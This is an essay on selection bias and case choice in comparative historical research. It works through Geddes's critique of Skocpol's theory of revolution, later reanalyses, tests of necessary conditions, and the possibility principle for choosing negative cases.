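Geddes accepted that these contrasts made the argument more persuasive. But they concern what happens after a foreign threat, not the threat itself. Skocpol had written in the book that defeats, threats of invasion and colonial struggles "directly contributed to virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crises", but she offered no comparison to show that such crises were less common without this pressure. Geddes found the claim especially doubtful because France was arguably the most powerful country in the world in the late eighteenth century, and certainly less threatened than its neighbours. If France counts as threatened, so must a great many countries that had no revolution.

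### The Latin American test

Ideally, Geddes would have found every country since 1789 with autonomous villages and a powerful, independent dominant class, and compared those that faced foreign threats with those that did not. Since this was impractical, she studied nine countries that she judged to have both features: Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay. Their elites owned land or mines and shared political power. Many of their peasants lived in self-governing villages that had long been in conflict with large landowners.

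This was a sensible way to isolate one link in the theory, because if all nine countries had the other conditions, differences in foreign threat could show whether threat mattered. The sample was not random, but Geddes argued that being in Latin America was not correlated with having a revolution, whereas being in East Asia was correlated with fast growth. In the working paper, she had recommended random selection when a population was too large to study in full. In the article, she allowed any selection rule uncorrelated with the outcome, and added that random sampling does not remove survivorship bias.

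One piece of Geddes's evidence about the villages is weak. She admitted that scholars might disagree about whether peasants in these countries were independent enough, and suggested that the best evidence of their independence was that several of the countries had had revolutions. This uses the outcome to establish one of its supposed causes. A researcher who did this for every case would find the cause wherever there had been a revolution.

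Geddes counted a country as threatened only if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory, because she wanted a criterion that nobody could dispute. France had faced a lesser threat before 1789. She allowed 20 years for a defeat to lead to revolution, which she defended only as a reasonable length of time. She used Skocpol's definition of revolution.

| | No revolution | Revolution |
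|---|---|---|
| Lost a war and was invaded or lost land | Bolivia (1839, 1883 and 1903), Peru (1839 and 1883), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) | Bolivia (1952, after a defeat in 1935) |
| No such defeat in the previous 20 years | All others | Mexico (1910), Nicaragua (1979) |

Geddes listed Cuba in 1959 as an intermediate case because its revolution did not involve massive uprisings from below. One of the eight defeats led to a revolution within 20 years, and two revolutions took place without a defeat. She concluded that Skocpol would have reached different conclusions from a broader range of cases.

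Geddes pointed out that the high threshold makes the two kinds of exception unequal as evidence. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 do not count against Skocpol, since both may have been under serious foreign pressure without losing a war. The seven defeats without revolution do count against her, because they were worse than anything France had suffered. But those seven are not all independent tests. Bolivia suffered four of the eight defeats in the table, which involve only four countries in all, and Peru and Bolivia appear together in both 1839 and 1883.

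Geddes acknowledged the test's weaknesses in both the working paper and the article. In the working paper, she called it "serious, though imperfect" and warned that the nine countries might share some characteristic that invalidated it, which is close to the objection her critics later made. In the article, she dropped both remarks and put more emphasis on disagreements about how to measure the variables.

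### Whether the theory applied to Latin America

Collier and Mahoney pointed out that Skocpol had limited her theory, in the introduction and conclusion of her book, to wealthy and politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies. She expected revolutions elsewhere to have different causes, because colonial rule, economic dependence and modern armies separate from the upper class had changed how those societies worked. None of Geddes's nine countries met these conditions, and Skocpol had explicitly excluded Mexico, Bolivia and Cuba. She would therefore have expected a different pattern in Latin America.

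This is a strong reply to the table. Geddes had assumed causal homogeneity between old European and Asian empires and former Spanish colonies, and she had not argued for it. Collier and Mahoney accept that a critic may challenge an author's scope conditions, but the critic has to make the challenge. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), took Geddes's side here, saying it was unclear why the theory should apply so narrowly. Skocpol's 1976 article gives him some support. She wrote there that the absence of the conditions she had found in France, Russia and China also explained why revolutions had failed or never happened in other societies. She was claiming some general significance for her theory, even though the same article deals with agrarian bureaucracies that had not fallen into dependent positions. (Mahoney and Goertz later returned to the question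 of which cases count for her theory.)

The scope reply does not supply the comparison that Geddes found missing. Skocpol named China, Russia, France, Prussia, Austria, Spain, Japan and Turkey as clear examples of agrarian bureaucracies, and wrote that all modernising societies of this type faced unavoidable challenges from abroad. If all of them faced foreign pressure, a simple comparison within the theory's scope cannot show that it caused anything. A researcher would have to measure how strong the pressure was in each country and see whether stronger pressure made revolution more likely. Skocpol did treat pressure as a matter of degree, and found that it did more to bring about the Russian Revolution than the French, but both countries had revolutions, so comparing them can't show whether pressure matters.

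Other scholars have disputed individual cases. Sekhon reports that Douglas Dion wanted to move Mexico and Nicaragua out of the revolution column, in which case every remaining revolution in the table would have followed a defeat. Jack Goldstone thought France itself had been fairly free of foreign threat before 1789 and concluded that war was neither necessary nor sufficient for states to break down. There are so few revolutions that reclassifying one or two is enough to change the result.

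### Reading the same table as a matter of probability

Sekhon set aside the dispute over scope and used Geddes's data. He argued that her table counts against Skocpol's claim only if that claim is deterministic, meaning that foreign threat is necessary or sufficient for revolution. Seven defeats without revolution show that such a threat is not sufficient. Sekhon also took the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua to show that it is not necessary, although this overlooks Geddes's caution that lesser threats may have been present. But a threat might make revolution more likely, as smoking makes cancer more likely without causing it in every smoker. Testing that requires comparing how often revolution follows a defeat with how often it happens without one.

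Revolution followed one of eight defeats, a rate of 12.5%. To calculate the rate without a defeat, Sekhon needed to know how many cases were in the cell Geddes had labelled "all others". Since she had allowed 20 years for a defeat to take effect, he counted every 20 years without a defeat or a revolution as one case.

He first made a cautious count, using only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table (Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras), which had 684 quiet years between them since independence. He then counted the quiet years of all nine countries up to 1989 and found 1,337.

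| | Four countries only | All nine countries |
|---|---|---|
| Years with no defeat or revolution | 684 | 1,337 |
| Number of 20-year periods | 34.2 | 66.85 |
| Revolutions without a defeat | 2 | 2 |
| Rate of revolution without a defeat | 2 ÷ (34.2 + 2) = 1 in 18.1, or 5.5% | 2 ÷ (66.85 + 2) = 1 in 34.4, or 2.9% |
| Rate of revolution after a defeat | 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% | 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% |

On the cautious count, revolution was therefore more than twice as likely after a defeat as otherwise, and on the fuller count over four times as likely. The cautious count is biased against Skocpol's argument because it includes the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua but none of the decades without revolution in those countries. Geddes was right that most of the defeats were not followed by revolution, but revolutions are so rare that one in eight is a high rate.

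The calculation also shows that one of Geddes's defences is incomplete. She conceded that a looser measure might count Mexico and Nicaragua as threatened, but replied that it would also add dozens of country-years with a threat and no revolution. That is a good answer to the claim that threats are sufficient for revolution, but not to the claim that they make it more likely. All three revolutions would then have followed a threat, so the rate of revolution without a threat would be zero, and the rate with one would be higher however many threatened countries without revolutions she added.

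Still, eight defeats and three revolutions are very little evidence. Sekhon thought the chi-squared test inappropriate for such small numbers, so he used a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about the two rates and updates it with the data. On the fuller count, it gave a probability of about 94% that revolution was more likely after a defeat. A rougher calculation gives weaker support for a link. If defeat made no difference and the three revolutions fell at random among the table's roughly 77 cases, at least one would fall among the eight defeats about 28% of the time.

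The result also depends entirely on Bolivia, whose revolution came 17 years after its defeat. If Geddes had allowed 15 years instead of 20, none of the eight defeats would have counted as leading to revolution, and the table would support her conclusion on Sekhon's reading as well. Neither Geddes nor Sekhon gave a reason from Skocpol's theory for the 20-year limit.

Even a reliable difference between the two rates would not prove that defeats cause revolutions. Sekhon notes that a weak state may be more likely both to be attacked and to have a revolution. If so, revolutions would be more common after defeats even if the defeats did no harm to the state. A historian can use the rate for countries that were never defeated to judge whether Bolivia would have had its revolution without losing the war, but only if those countries were otherwise similar.

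It is also doubtful that Skocpol meant the claim to be about probability. Sekhon quotes her as writing in 1984 that comparative historians look for causes that combine "necessarily (rather than probably)" to produce an outcome. James Mahoney has defended the looser reading because she compares degrees of threat as well as its presence or absence. Her sentence about "virtually all" revolutionary crises is about how many revolutions had foreign pressure behind them, not the chance that pressure leads to revolution. In Geddes's table, only one revolution in three followed a defeat.

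Sekhon said explicitly that his reanalysis did not justify Skocpol's research design. She had selected on the dependent variable and had not provided the data needed to compare the two rates. Sekhon could compare them only because Geddes had collected some data to criticise the theory, and those data provide the strongest statistical support for it in this exchange.

### Choosing when to stop

Geddes extended the critique to studies of a single country over time, where the researcher has to choose a final year. Her main example was the economist Albert Hirschman's essay on inflation in Chile. Hirschman suggested that inflation could let rival groups compete without violence, and that they would eventually see that this competition was futile and bring inflation under control. His data ended in 1961. Inflation was 33% in both 1958 and 1959, then 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, so it looked as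 if Chile might have learned to control it.

Inflation soon climbed again. Geddes thought the stabilisation policies of a conservative president, who had won office in 1958 with only 31% of the vote, better explained the two years of low inflation. She argued that ending a study when the outcome is unusually high or low amounts to selecting on the dependent variable.

Collier and Mahoney agreed that conclusions based on the last few years are risky, but they did not consider this selection bias, since an odd final year could mislead a researcher in either direction. They also found that Geddes had been unfair to Hirschman, because her quotation from his conclusion left out a sentence allowing for the opposite reading, that the groups might learn nothing and "nothing is resolved". The published article adds an example missing from the working paper, Raúl Prebisch's finding that the prices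 of primary products were falling relative to those of other goods. Geddes said that later studies with different end dates had failed to reproduce this finding. Collier and Mahoney replied that the last two figures in Prebisch's series actually went against his conclusion, so an unusual ending could not have led him to it. Geddes later reused her article's title for a chapter of *Paradigms and Sand Castles*, but changed the subtitle to "Selection Bias and Related Issues", which suits the Chilean example better.

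The problem affects any study of movements that were still active when the author stopped counting, including Geddes's. She noted that long peasant insurgencies in El Salvador, Peru and Guatemala had not yet led to revolution but still might. A victory in any of the three would have added another revolution without a defeat to her table.

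## Deciding whether a claim needs failed cases at all

Geddes disagreed with Skocpol's defenders partly about what Skocpol had claimed. The seven defeats without a revolution refute the claim that defeat always leads to revolution, but they aren't evidence against the claim that revolution never happens without a foreign threat. Whether an author needs many failed cases or none depends on the kind of claim. Most historical claims about how people gain power are of five kinds.

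### Five kinds of claim

The most modest claim is that something is possible, for example that a small movement can take over a large state. One success proves this, but only for similar conditions. The Bolsheviks took over a state that the First World War had already overwhelmed, so their success doesn't show that a similar party could take over a stable state in peacetime. One success also doesn't show how often such movements succeed. And the case has to fit the claim. A leader whom an army installed isn't an example of gaining power through persuasion.

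If a condition is *necessary*, the outcome never occurs without it. If state crises are necessary for social revolution, every social revolution follows a state crisis, though many crises may not lead to one. Only a revolution without a crisis could refute the claim, so the researcher should examine revolutions.

If a condition is *sufficient*, the outcome always follows it. To test whether a state crisis is sufficient for revolution, the researcher should collect state crises and look for one that led to no revolution. The political scientist Douglas Dion gives an example in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (2011), the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article. If the United States had a state crisis in 1876, that crisis is a counterexample, because no revolution followed. A researcher who studied only revolutions would miss it.

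An author may instead claim that a factor raises the chance of the outcome. Showing this requires successes and failures, both with and without the factor, as in the two-by-two tables above. Authors sometimes think they have shown it when they have only counted how often the outcome follows the factor. Haggard, Goertz and Peh, in *Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*, cite Graham Allison's finding that 12 of 16 confrontations between a rising power and a ruling one ended in war. The four peaceful cases refute the claim that such confrontations always end in war. But the 12 wars don't show that a rising power makes war more likely, unless other pairs of powers fought less often.

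Finally, an author may only want to explain how something happened in one case, such as Russia in 1917. Levy distinguishes this purpose from generating or testing a general hypothesis. Most of the evidence will come from the case itself.

Authors don't always make clear which kind of claim they mean, but their wording often shows it. "Can" suggests possibility, "only if" and "prerequisite" suggest necessity, and "whenever" suggests sufficiency. Dion reread several works that critics had accused of selection bias and found the language of necessity in all of them. Frederic Deyo had called the acquiescence of labour a prerequisite for development in East Asia. But Dion also found that some authors' wording was mixed. Porter wrote that advantages in all four of the areas he studied were necessary for lasting success in advanced industries, but elsewhere that an advantage in all four was not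 a prerequisite for competitive advantage. Skocpol used the language of both sufficiency and necessity. When an author makes both claims, a reader should check each one, using different cases.

### Testing a necessary condition on successes

Dion's main argument is that choosing cases by their outcome is the right way to test a necessary condition. A movement that won power without gifted persuasion would disprove the claim that such persuasion is necessary for winning, and only successful movements can provide that counterexample. A gifted persuader who failed would not disprove the claim, because a necessary condition does not guarantee success. Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz defended the same design in *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), which also dealt with measurement error and with conditions that are necessary but trivial. Claims about necessary conditions are common.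 Goertz counted more than 150 of them in three decades of social science, according to a 2008 review of the essay collection *Necessary Conditions*.

Dion also showed that a test of this kind may need very few cases. Suppose five successful movements all had a gifted persuader. If the gift is necessary, this was certain to happen. The researcher needs a rival hypothesis to compare it with, and one option is that half of all successful movements have a gifted persuader. The probability of finding the gift in five out of five would then be 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.03. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

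P(necessary given n out of n) = 1 ÷ (1 + rⁿ)

where r is the share of successes that have the condition under the rival hypothesis. With r at 0.5 and n at 5, the result is about 97%.

| Successes examined, all with the condition | Probability it is necessary, if the rival figure is 50% | Probability it is necessary, if the rival figure is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 53% |
| 4 | 94% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 63% |
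| 10 | 99.9% | 74% |
| 28 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The result depends heavily on the rival figure. Against a rival of 90%, five cases raise the probability only slightly, and it takes 28 to reach 95% (Dion's own table gives 29). Dion thought this was the hardest objection for Skocpol to meet, since a critic could say that anyone who looks for a state crisis will find one almost anywhere. The same objection applies to persuaders, because if nearly everyone who builds a movement speaks well, the right rival figure is closer to 90% than to 50%, and five eloquent winners are weak evidence that eloquence is necessary.

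The starting odds also matter, but less. A sceptic who gave the hypothesis a 10% chance at the start would reach 78% after five cases and would need eight to pass 95%.

All these figures assume that the researcher chose the condition before looking at the cases. An author who reads five biographies and then looks for what the subjects have in common has much weaker evidence. If 100 unrelated features were each present in half of all successful leaders, about three of them would appear in all five biographies by chance. A fair test needs successes that the author had not seen when forming the hypothesis.

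The sample of successes must also be fair. Dion warns against choosing successes in a way that is related to the condition being tested. He noticed that Skocpol had come to the French case through the literature on political development in Western Europe, which focuses particularly on state crises, so she might have missed revolutions that happened without one. Similarly, a list of successful leaders taken from a book on great orators can't show whether a leader needs oratory to succeed.

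### Exceptions and miscoded cases

A single real exception disproves a strict claim of necessity. This makes the test powerful but also fragile, because an apparent exception may be a mistake. Suppose the researcher wrongly records that one of the five winners lacked the gift. Under the formula for a strict condition, the probability that the gift is necessary drops from 97% to zero. If the researcher allows for a 5% chance of misjudging any case, four out of five leaves that probability at about 57%, which hardly favours either side. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, warns that measurement error can dramatically change the conclusions researchers draw from methods of this type.

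The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A biographer who assumes that a successful leader must have been persuasive will find signs of persuasiveness in anyone, and so will miss a real exception. Dion describes how this can happen across a whole literature. One scholar finds something unusual in a few cases, and later scholars, in good faith, stretch its definition until it fits every case.

If researchers claim that a condition is present in almost all successes, say 95%, a single miscoded case will not refute the claim. Five cases are still enough to distinguish 95% from a rival figure of 50%. Distinguishing it from 90% takes more than fifty, and there may not be that many successful revolutions to examine.

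### Trivial conditions

Having members is a necessary condition for a movement's success, and no number of successful cases will refute that. But it doesn't help predict which movements will win, because failed movements had members too.

Failed movements obviously have members too, but for other conditions a researcher has to look at the failures to find out whether they share the condition. Suppose that in the invented population of 1,000 movements, all 20 winners published a newspaper. If 970 of the 980 failures also published one, then 20 of the 990 movements with newspapers won, or about 2%, almost the same as the rate for all movements. If only 80 of the failures published one, then 20 of 100 won, or 20%. A newspaper is necessary in both cases, because no movement won without one, but knowing that a movement had one is informative about its chances only in the second.

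Goertz (2006), in *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, proposed a way to measure how trivial a condition is. *Realists and Idealists in QCA*, a paper on qualitative comparative analysis (a method that looks for combinations of conditions behind an outcome), notes that the supposedly necessary conditions in applied work are still often trivial.

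Loosening the definition of a condition can save the claim that it is necessary, but it also weakens the evidence for that claim. This affects Dion's defence of Skocpol. Geddes had warned that a measure of threat loose enough to cover Mexico and Nicaragua would also add dozens of cases without revolutions. Dion replied that those cases are irrelevant to a claim of necessity. He is right that they can't refute it, but they bring the condition closer to triviality. They also raise the rival figure, so each revolution that follows a threat becomes weaker evidence.

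Dion doubted that failures could do much to separate real necessary conditions from false ones. He imagined a researcher who tests conditions for an American presidential election by comparing times with and without one. The comparison would reject oxygen because it is present at both times, although an election without oxygen is impossible. It would accept election-night television programmes because they seldom appear on other nights, although they don't make elections possible. Comparing successes with failures therefore shows whether a condition distinguishes them, but the researcher needs other evidence, such as the order of events, to find out whether it is a cause.

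### Whether failures can also test necessity

"Nobody wins without the gift" means that everyone without the gift fails, so a researcher could test the claim by studying people without the gift and looking for one who won.

Dion used this equivalence to reinterpret a study of international crises by Richard Lebow. Lebow had listed four conditions as necessary for deterrence to succeed, including a clear commitment and the means to defend it. He examined 13 crises in which one side tested the other's commitment. Eight met all four conditions and five did not, but deterrence failed in all 13, and Lebow took the eight as evidence against the theory. Dion objected that meeting a necessary condition doesn't guarantee success, so the eight cases don't count against a claim of necessity. He then counted the other five as support for the theory, since deterrence had failed where the conditions were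 missing. But Lebow's data contained only crises, so any case where deterrence succeeded without the conditions would have been left out. The five cases don't support the claim of necessity because they could not have turned out differently.

Seawright (2002) argued in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation* that every case in a carefully defined population helps test whether a condition is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Earlier authors had thought some cases irrelevant because they assumed that the outcome, or the condition, would be equally common whether or not the hypothesis was true. Seawright considered this assumption generally unjustified. He reanalysed two well-known studies and found that sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only from cases with the outcome.

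Suppose 20 movements without a gifted persuader all failed. If such movements had a 20% chance of winning, all 20 would fail only about 1% of the time, so the failures are strong evidence that a gifted persuader is necessary. If the chance was 2%, all 20 would fail 67% of the time, so the failures are weak evidence. In that case, a researcher starting from even odds would need 146 failures to become 95% confident that a gifted persuader is necessary. Five successes that all had a gifted persuader would give 97% confidence if the rival hypothesis is that only half of successful movements have one.

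Kevin Clarke's comment on Seawright, *The Reverend and the Ravens*, connected the question to a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe appears to be evidence about ravens. A common Bayesian answer is that the shoe is evidence, but extremely weak evidence, because so many things are neither black nor ravens. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002), in *Watching Your Posterior*, welcomed the constructive spirit of Seawright's article but recognised it as a fundamental critique of both their procedure and Dion's.

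For rare outcomes such as revolutions, it makes sense to begin with the successes whichever side is right, because each success can do much more than a failure to refute the claim. The researcher then needs failures to check whether the claim is trivial. Seawright's requirement of a carefully defined population also matters, because without it a researcher could add hundreds of places where the outcome was never possible and count each one as support. The possibility principle is meant to prevent this.

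### Explaining the cases that occurred

Many scholars who study successes want to explain particular outcomes, not estimate a factor's average effect. Mahoney and Goertz (2006), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, distinguish research on the causes of effects, which starts from an outcome and works backwards, from research on the effects of causes, which starts from a factor and estimates its average effect. Asking why the space shuttle Challenger exploded is research of the first kind, and nobody thinks the question unscientific. On their reading, Skocpol's research was also of this kind, because she wanted to explain all three social revolutions that fell within the limits she had set for her theory.

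Explanations like this usually combine several causes. Mahoney and Goertz use the philosopher J. L. Mackie's idea of an *INUS condition*, a factor that is neither necessary nor sufficient by itself but is an essential part of a combination that is sufficient. Persuasion might have been essential to one victory in combination with a lost war and a divided elite, even though other movements won without it and most persuasive leaders failed. Failed orators alone do not refute this claim, but a movement that had the same combination and lost would, because the combination is supposed to be sufficient. Anyone who makes the claim should therefore look for such movements.

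Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, answer the charge of selection bias by arguing that the statistical warning applies to researchers who generalise from a sample to a larger population. If a historian has studied every case to which the theory applies, there is no larger population, and the usual problem does not arise. They add that historians may not draw the limits of a theory wherever they like. They justify narrow limits on the grounds that these theories try to include every important cause of each outcome, and each new country is likely to bring in causes that the theory has left out.

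This is a good answer for someone who claims to explain three revolutions. It doesn't help someone who claims that foreign pressure makes revolution more likely, for the same reason that Pape's complete list of suicide attacks could not show the effect of occupation. The distinction affects a lot of research. Mahoney and Terrie sampled 107 articles from three leading comparative politics journals and classed just under half as comparative-historical analysis by their main criteria, which include explaining particular outcomes.

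Haggard, Goertz and Peh defend a more systematic approach, in which the researcher lists every case within a stated scope, traces the causes in each and reports how many fit. The scope is essential because it determines the denominator. Most of the studies they found cover about five to 70 cases. Haggard and his colleagues include Skocpol's study, assuming that she identified every social revolution within her scope, although she never listed all the cases within it. Leaving out one case of four does more damage than leaving out one of ten.

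Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman identified 16 democracies that slid towards autocracy and found that 15 were relatively polarised. They measured polarisation against regional benchmarks, which gives some protection against a trivial result, and in their case histories they found clear evidence in 14 that polarisation had contributed to the decline. This is good evidence that polarisation is nearly always part of how democracies decline. To learn how likely a polarised democracy is to decline, a researcher would also need to count the polarised democracies that did not.

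The sociologist Charles Ragin developed a method for studies in which every case has the same outcome. He writes that students often asked him how to analyse such cases and that the textbook answer was "Don't do it." His *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023) separates questions about how an outcome happens from questions about its distribution. A survey might find that marijuana use is common among musicians, but to learn how people become users, Howard Becker studied users and their experiences of learning to use the drug.

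Classic analytic induction looks for conditions that every positive case shares. When a case lacks one, the researcher either narrows the definition of the outcome to exclude that case or revises the explanation to include it. Ragin's generalised version accepts conditions that most cases share, and treats them as parts of a recipe. It counts negative cases as instances of a different outcome, to be analysed separately.

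Pursuing an exception in this way can lead to a discovery. Dion gives the example of the economic historian Robert Fogel, who wondered why economic arguments against slavery had gained support in the United States between 1843 and 1857, when the economy was generally prosperous. This was puzzling only if such arguments need hard times to succeed. Fogel found that the prosperity had concealed a depression among northern workers. But a researcher who keeps adjusting an explanation until it fits every known case has not yet tested it. Ragin acknowledges the limits of generalised analytic induction, describing it as mainly descriptive and an aid to interpreting causes.

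All of these approaches depend on tracing the steps within each case. This can rule out a proposed cause, for instance if the soldiers had already changed sides before they heard the famous speech. It can also support one, for instance through letters in which officers explain why they switched. But calling the speech a cause means that events would have gone differently without it, and similar cases without such a speech often help in judging that. Even a correct account of one victory doesn't show how often the same approach succeeds elsewhere.

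### Matching cases to claims

| Claim | Cases needed | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | One well-documented success | Treating "it can happen" as "it is likely", or ignoring the conditions that made it possible |
| This condition is necessary | Successes chosen without regard to the condition, then failures to check for triviality | Testing the condition on the same cases that suggested it, or stretching its definition to cover exceptions |
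| This condition is sufficient | Cases with the condition, whatever their outcome | Looking only at successes, where no counterexample can appear |
| This factor raises the chance | Successes and failures, with and without the factor | Reporting how many successes had the factor and stopping there |
| This is how it happened in one case | Detailed evidence from that case, and preferably a similar case that turned out differently | Turning the explanation of one case into a general rule |

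## Choosing failed cases by the possibility principle

A researcher who needs failed cases usually has far too many to choose from. Mahoney and Goertz (2004) point out in *The Possibility Principle* that if every country in every year is a case, history contains millions of non-revolutions. Skocpol studied three social revolutions and a handful of places that avoided one, but did not include the United States in 1900, Canada in 1890 or Australia in 1950. Hardly anyone thinks the United States in 1900 tests a theory of revolution, but it is harder to justify excluding it without also letting researchers ignore failures that count against their theories.

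### Ravens and revolutions

Philosophers know this problem as Hempel's ravens paradox, in which a white shoe counts as evidence that all ravens are black. The paradox follows if we assume, as seems reasonable, that cases that fit a general statement support it and that evidence for a statement also supports any logically equivalent statement.

The claim that every social revolution follows a state crisis has the same structure. It means that countries without a state crisis never have a social revolution. The United States in 1900 fits that claim, as does almost any other country in a year without unrest. An author could collect thousands of such confirmations without learning anything about revolutions.

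Some invented numbers show how weak the shoe is as evidence. Suppose there are a million things that aren't black, and ten of them are ravens if the hypothesis is false. Someone picks one at random and finds a shoe. The chance of picking something other than a raven is 100% if the hypothesis is true and 99.999% if it is false, so the shoe shifts the odds by about one part in 100,000. The United States in 1900 is even weaker evidence. It had practically no chance of a social revolution whether or not revolutions need state crises, so the absence of one doesn't shift the odds at all. A researcher who counts it as support is treating it as a test the theory could have failed.

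### How impossible cases distort a comparison

Cases where revolution was impossible distort a statistical comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revolution was possible in 20 cases. Ten had a state crisis and ten did not, and five in each group had a revolution, so the crisis made no difference. A researcher then adds 980 calm, prosperous cases with no crisis and no chance of revolution. Revolution now occurs in 5 of the 10 cases with a crisis and 5 of the 990 without one, so the crisis wrongly appears to matter.

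| | Possible cases only | With 980 impossible cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutions among cases with a crisis | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Revolutions among cases without a crisis | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |
| Correlation between crisis and revolution | 0 | 0.49 |

The added cases have created a strong correlation where there was none. Ragin warns of this effect and adds that the larger sample also shrinks the standard errors, which makes the false relationship look more certain. In a study of protests against International Monetary Fund (IMF) austerity programmes, he would therefore include only countries with heavy debts and extensive IMF negotiations, not the whole developing world.

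*Appendix F*, which covers negative cases in a study of government intervention, gives the opposite warning. It interprets Mahoney and Goertz as saying that irrelevant cases mainly hide a real relationship, so a researcher who finds one despite them can be more confident in it. Irrelevant cases can either hide or exaggerate a relationship, depending on whether they have the supposed cause. Suppose that eight of ten movements with a gifted persuader won power, compared with two of ten without. If a critic adds 80 movements led by gifted persuaders in states too stable to fall, the success rate with the gift drops from 80% to about 9%, below the 20% for movements without it. An enthusiast who instead added movements without gifted persuaders in such states would lower the 20% rate and make persuasion look more effective.

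### The principle and its two rules

Mahoney and Goertz's possibility principle is "to select only negative cases where the outcome of interest is possible". They turn this into two rules.

- **Rule of inclusion.** A negative case is relevant if its value on at least one explanatory factor favours the outcome.
- **Rule of exclusion.** A negative case is irrelevant if its value on some factor rules the outcome out. This rule takes priority, so it removes a case even when other factors favour the outcome.

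A country needs only one of the conditions for revolution to meet the rule of inclusion. The United States in 1900 is excluded because it had neither a collapsing state nor peasant villages ready to revolt.

The rule of exclusion needs stronger evidence. A claim that a factor makes revolution impossible treats the factor's absence as a necessary condition for revolution, so a single revolution in which the factor was present would refute it. Researchers should therefore check a proposed exclusion against the successful cases before using it to discard failed ones.

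Scope conditions differ from both rules because they limit where a theory applies, usually because the author expects causes to work differently elsewhere. They can remove successes as well as failures. Ragin's invented example has 60 indebted countries, 30 of which had protests against the IMF. Severe austerity preceded 25 of the protests, and the five exceptions were all in middle-income countries. If the researcher limits the theory to low-income countries, 45 countries and 20 protests remain, and austerity preceded every protest. Protests were possible in the middle-income countries, since they happened there, but the researcher leaves them out because the theory no longer covers them. Researchers could remove the exceptions to almost any theory this way, so Ragin wants them to make such changes openly.

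### Skocpol's failures under the rules

Most of Skocpol's contrasting cases pass the rule of inclusion easily. Britain in 1640–60 and Germany in 1848 both had a split elite, although their peasants depended on landlords. Russia in 1905 was losing a war with Japan and had cohesive villages, but its army stayed largely intact and restored order.

Prussia and Japan are harder to classify because their relevance depends on which links in Skocpol's causal chain count as explanatory factors. If foreign threat counts, both are relevant, since both faced severe threats. If only the later links count, namely a split elite and peasants able to rebel, they look much less relevant. But leaving them out would remove the cases that show what happens when a threatened state has no independent landed class to obstruct it. Mikkelsen (2017) notes in *Negative Case Selection* that Skocpol used Japan in this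 way because the Meiji Restoration brought a political crisis much like that of pre-revolutionary France. It makes sense to keep such cases and to count the early links in a chain as explanatory factors.

The rules also clarify the dispute over Latin America. Geddes chose her nine countries because she judged that they had autonomous villages and independent elites. Both features favour revolution in Skocpol's theory, so the rule of inclusion admits all nine, even in decades without a foreign threat. They can be left out of the test only if they fall outside Skocpol's scope conditions. A critic who says that revolution was impossible in Peru needs different evidence from one who says that Skocpol's theory was never about Peru.

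Sekhon's comparison, which used the long quiet periods in these countries to show that revolution was more likely after a defeat, can be checked in a similar way. His fuller count has about 67 quiet periods of 20 years each. Revolution would be as common without a defeat as after one only if it was possible in no more than 14 of those periods. A sceptic would therefore have to show that revolution was impossible in nearly four-fifths of them, which is difficult if the villages and elites were as Geddes described them.

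### Communist bids for power, 1917 to 1924

Lenin is a standard example in arguments about persuasive leaders, so other communist attempts to take power in his time are an obvious source of failed cases. The population is every organised attempt between November 1917 and December 1924 by communists, or by socialists who soon became communists, to take over the government of a European state. This includes Bavaria, which was part of Germany but had its own government. It leaves out Latvia and Slovakia in 1919, where invading Red armies brought communist governments with them. It also leaves out the Ruhr in 1920, where armed workers fought the German army after a right-wing coup but had no agreed plan to take over the state. A specialist might add other cases.

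If the theory is that three factors help a bid succeed, the researcher should fix the definitions before coding begins and base them only on what was true when the bid began.

- **Leadership:** contemporaries already regarded one of the leaders as an exceptional speaker or writer.
- **Following:** the party or its alliance had at least 100,000 members or a sixth of the national vote.
- **Army:** the government had no army able and willing to defend it in the capital.

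The codes below are illustrative. They follow the broad outlines in general histories, and several are open to dispute.

| Bid | Leadership | Following | Army | Relevant? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, November 1917 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Bolsheviks took power and kept it |
| Finland, January 1918 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Reds held Helsinki for about 11 weeks, then lost a civil war |
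| Berlin, January 1919 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Government troops put down the rising in about a week |
| Hungary, March 1919 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The communists governed for 133 days |
| Bavaria, April 1919 | No | No | Yes | Yes | The communists held Munich for under three weeks |
| Vienna, June 1919 | No | No | No | No | Police arrested the leaders beforehand and fired on the crowd |
| Germany, March 1921 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Most workers did not join, and police and troops put down the rest |
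| Bulgaria, September 1923 | No | Yes | No | Yes | The army defeated the rising within weeks |
| Germany, October 1923 | No | Yes | No | Yes | The party called off the rising, but Hamburg rose anyway and lost |
| Estonia, December 1924 | No | No | No | No | The army defeated about 300 fighters within hours |

The rule of inclusion keeps eight of the ten bids. It excludes Vienna and Estonia because none of the three factors favoured them. Estonia's exclusion depends on the threshold for a following, which is set at a sixth of the vote. A communist-led list had won roughly a tenth there in 1923, so lowering the threshold to a little under a tenth would include Estonia.

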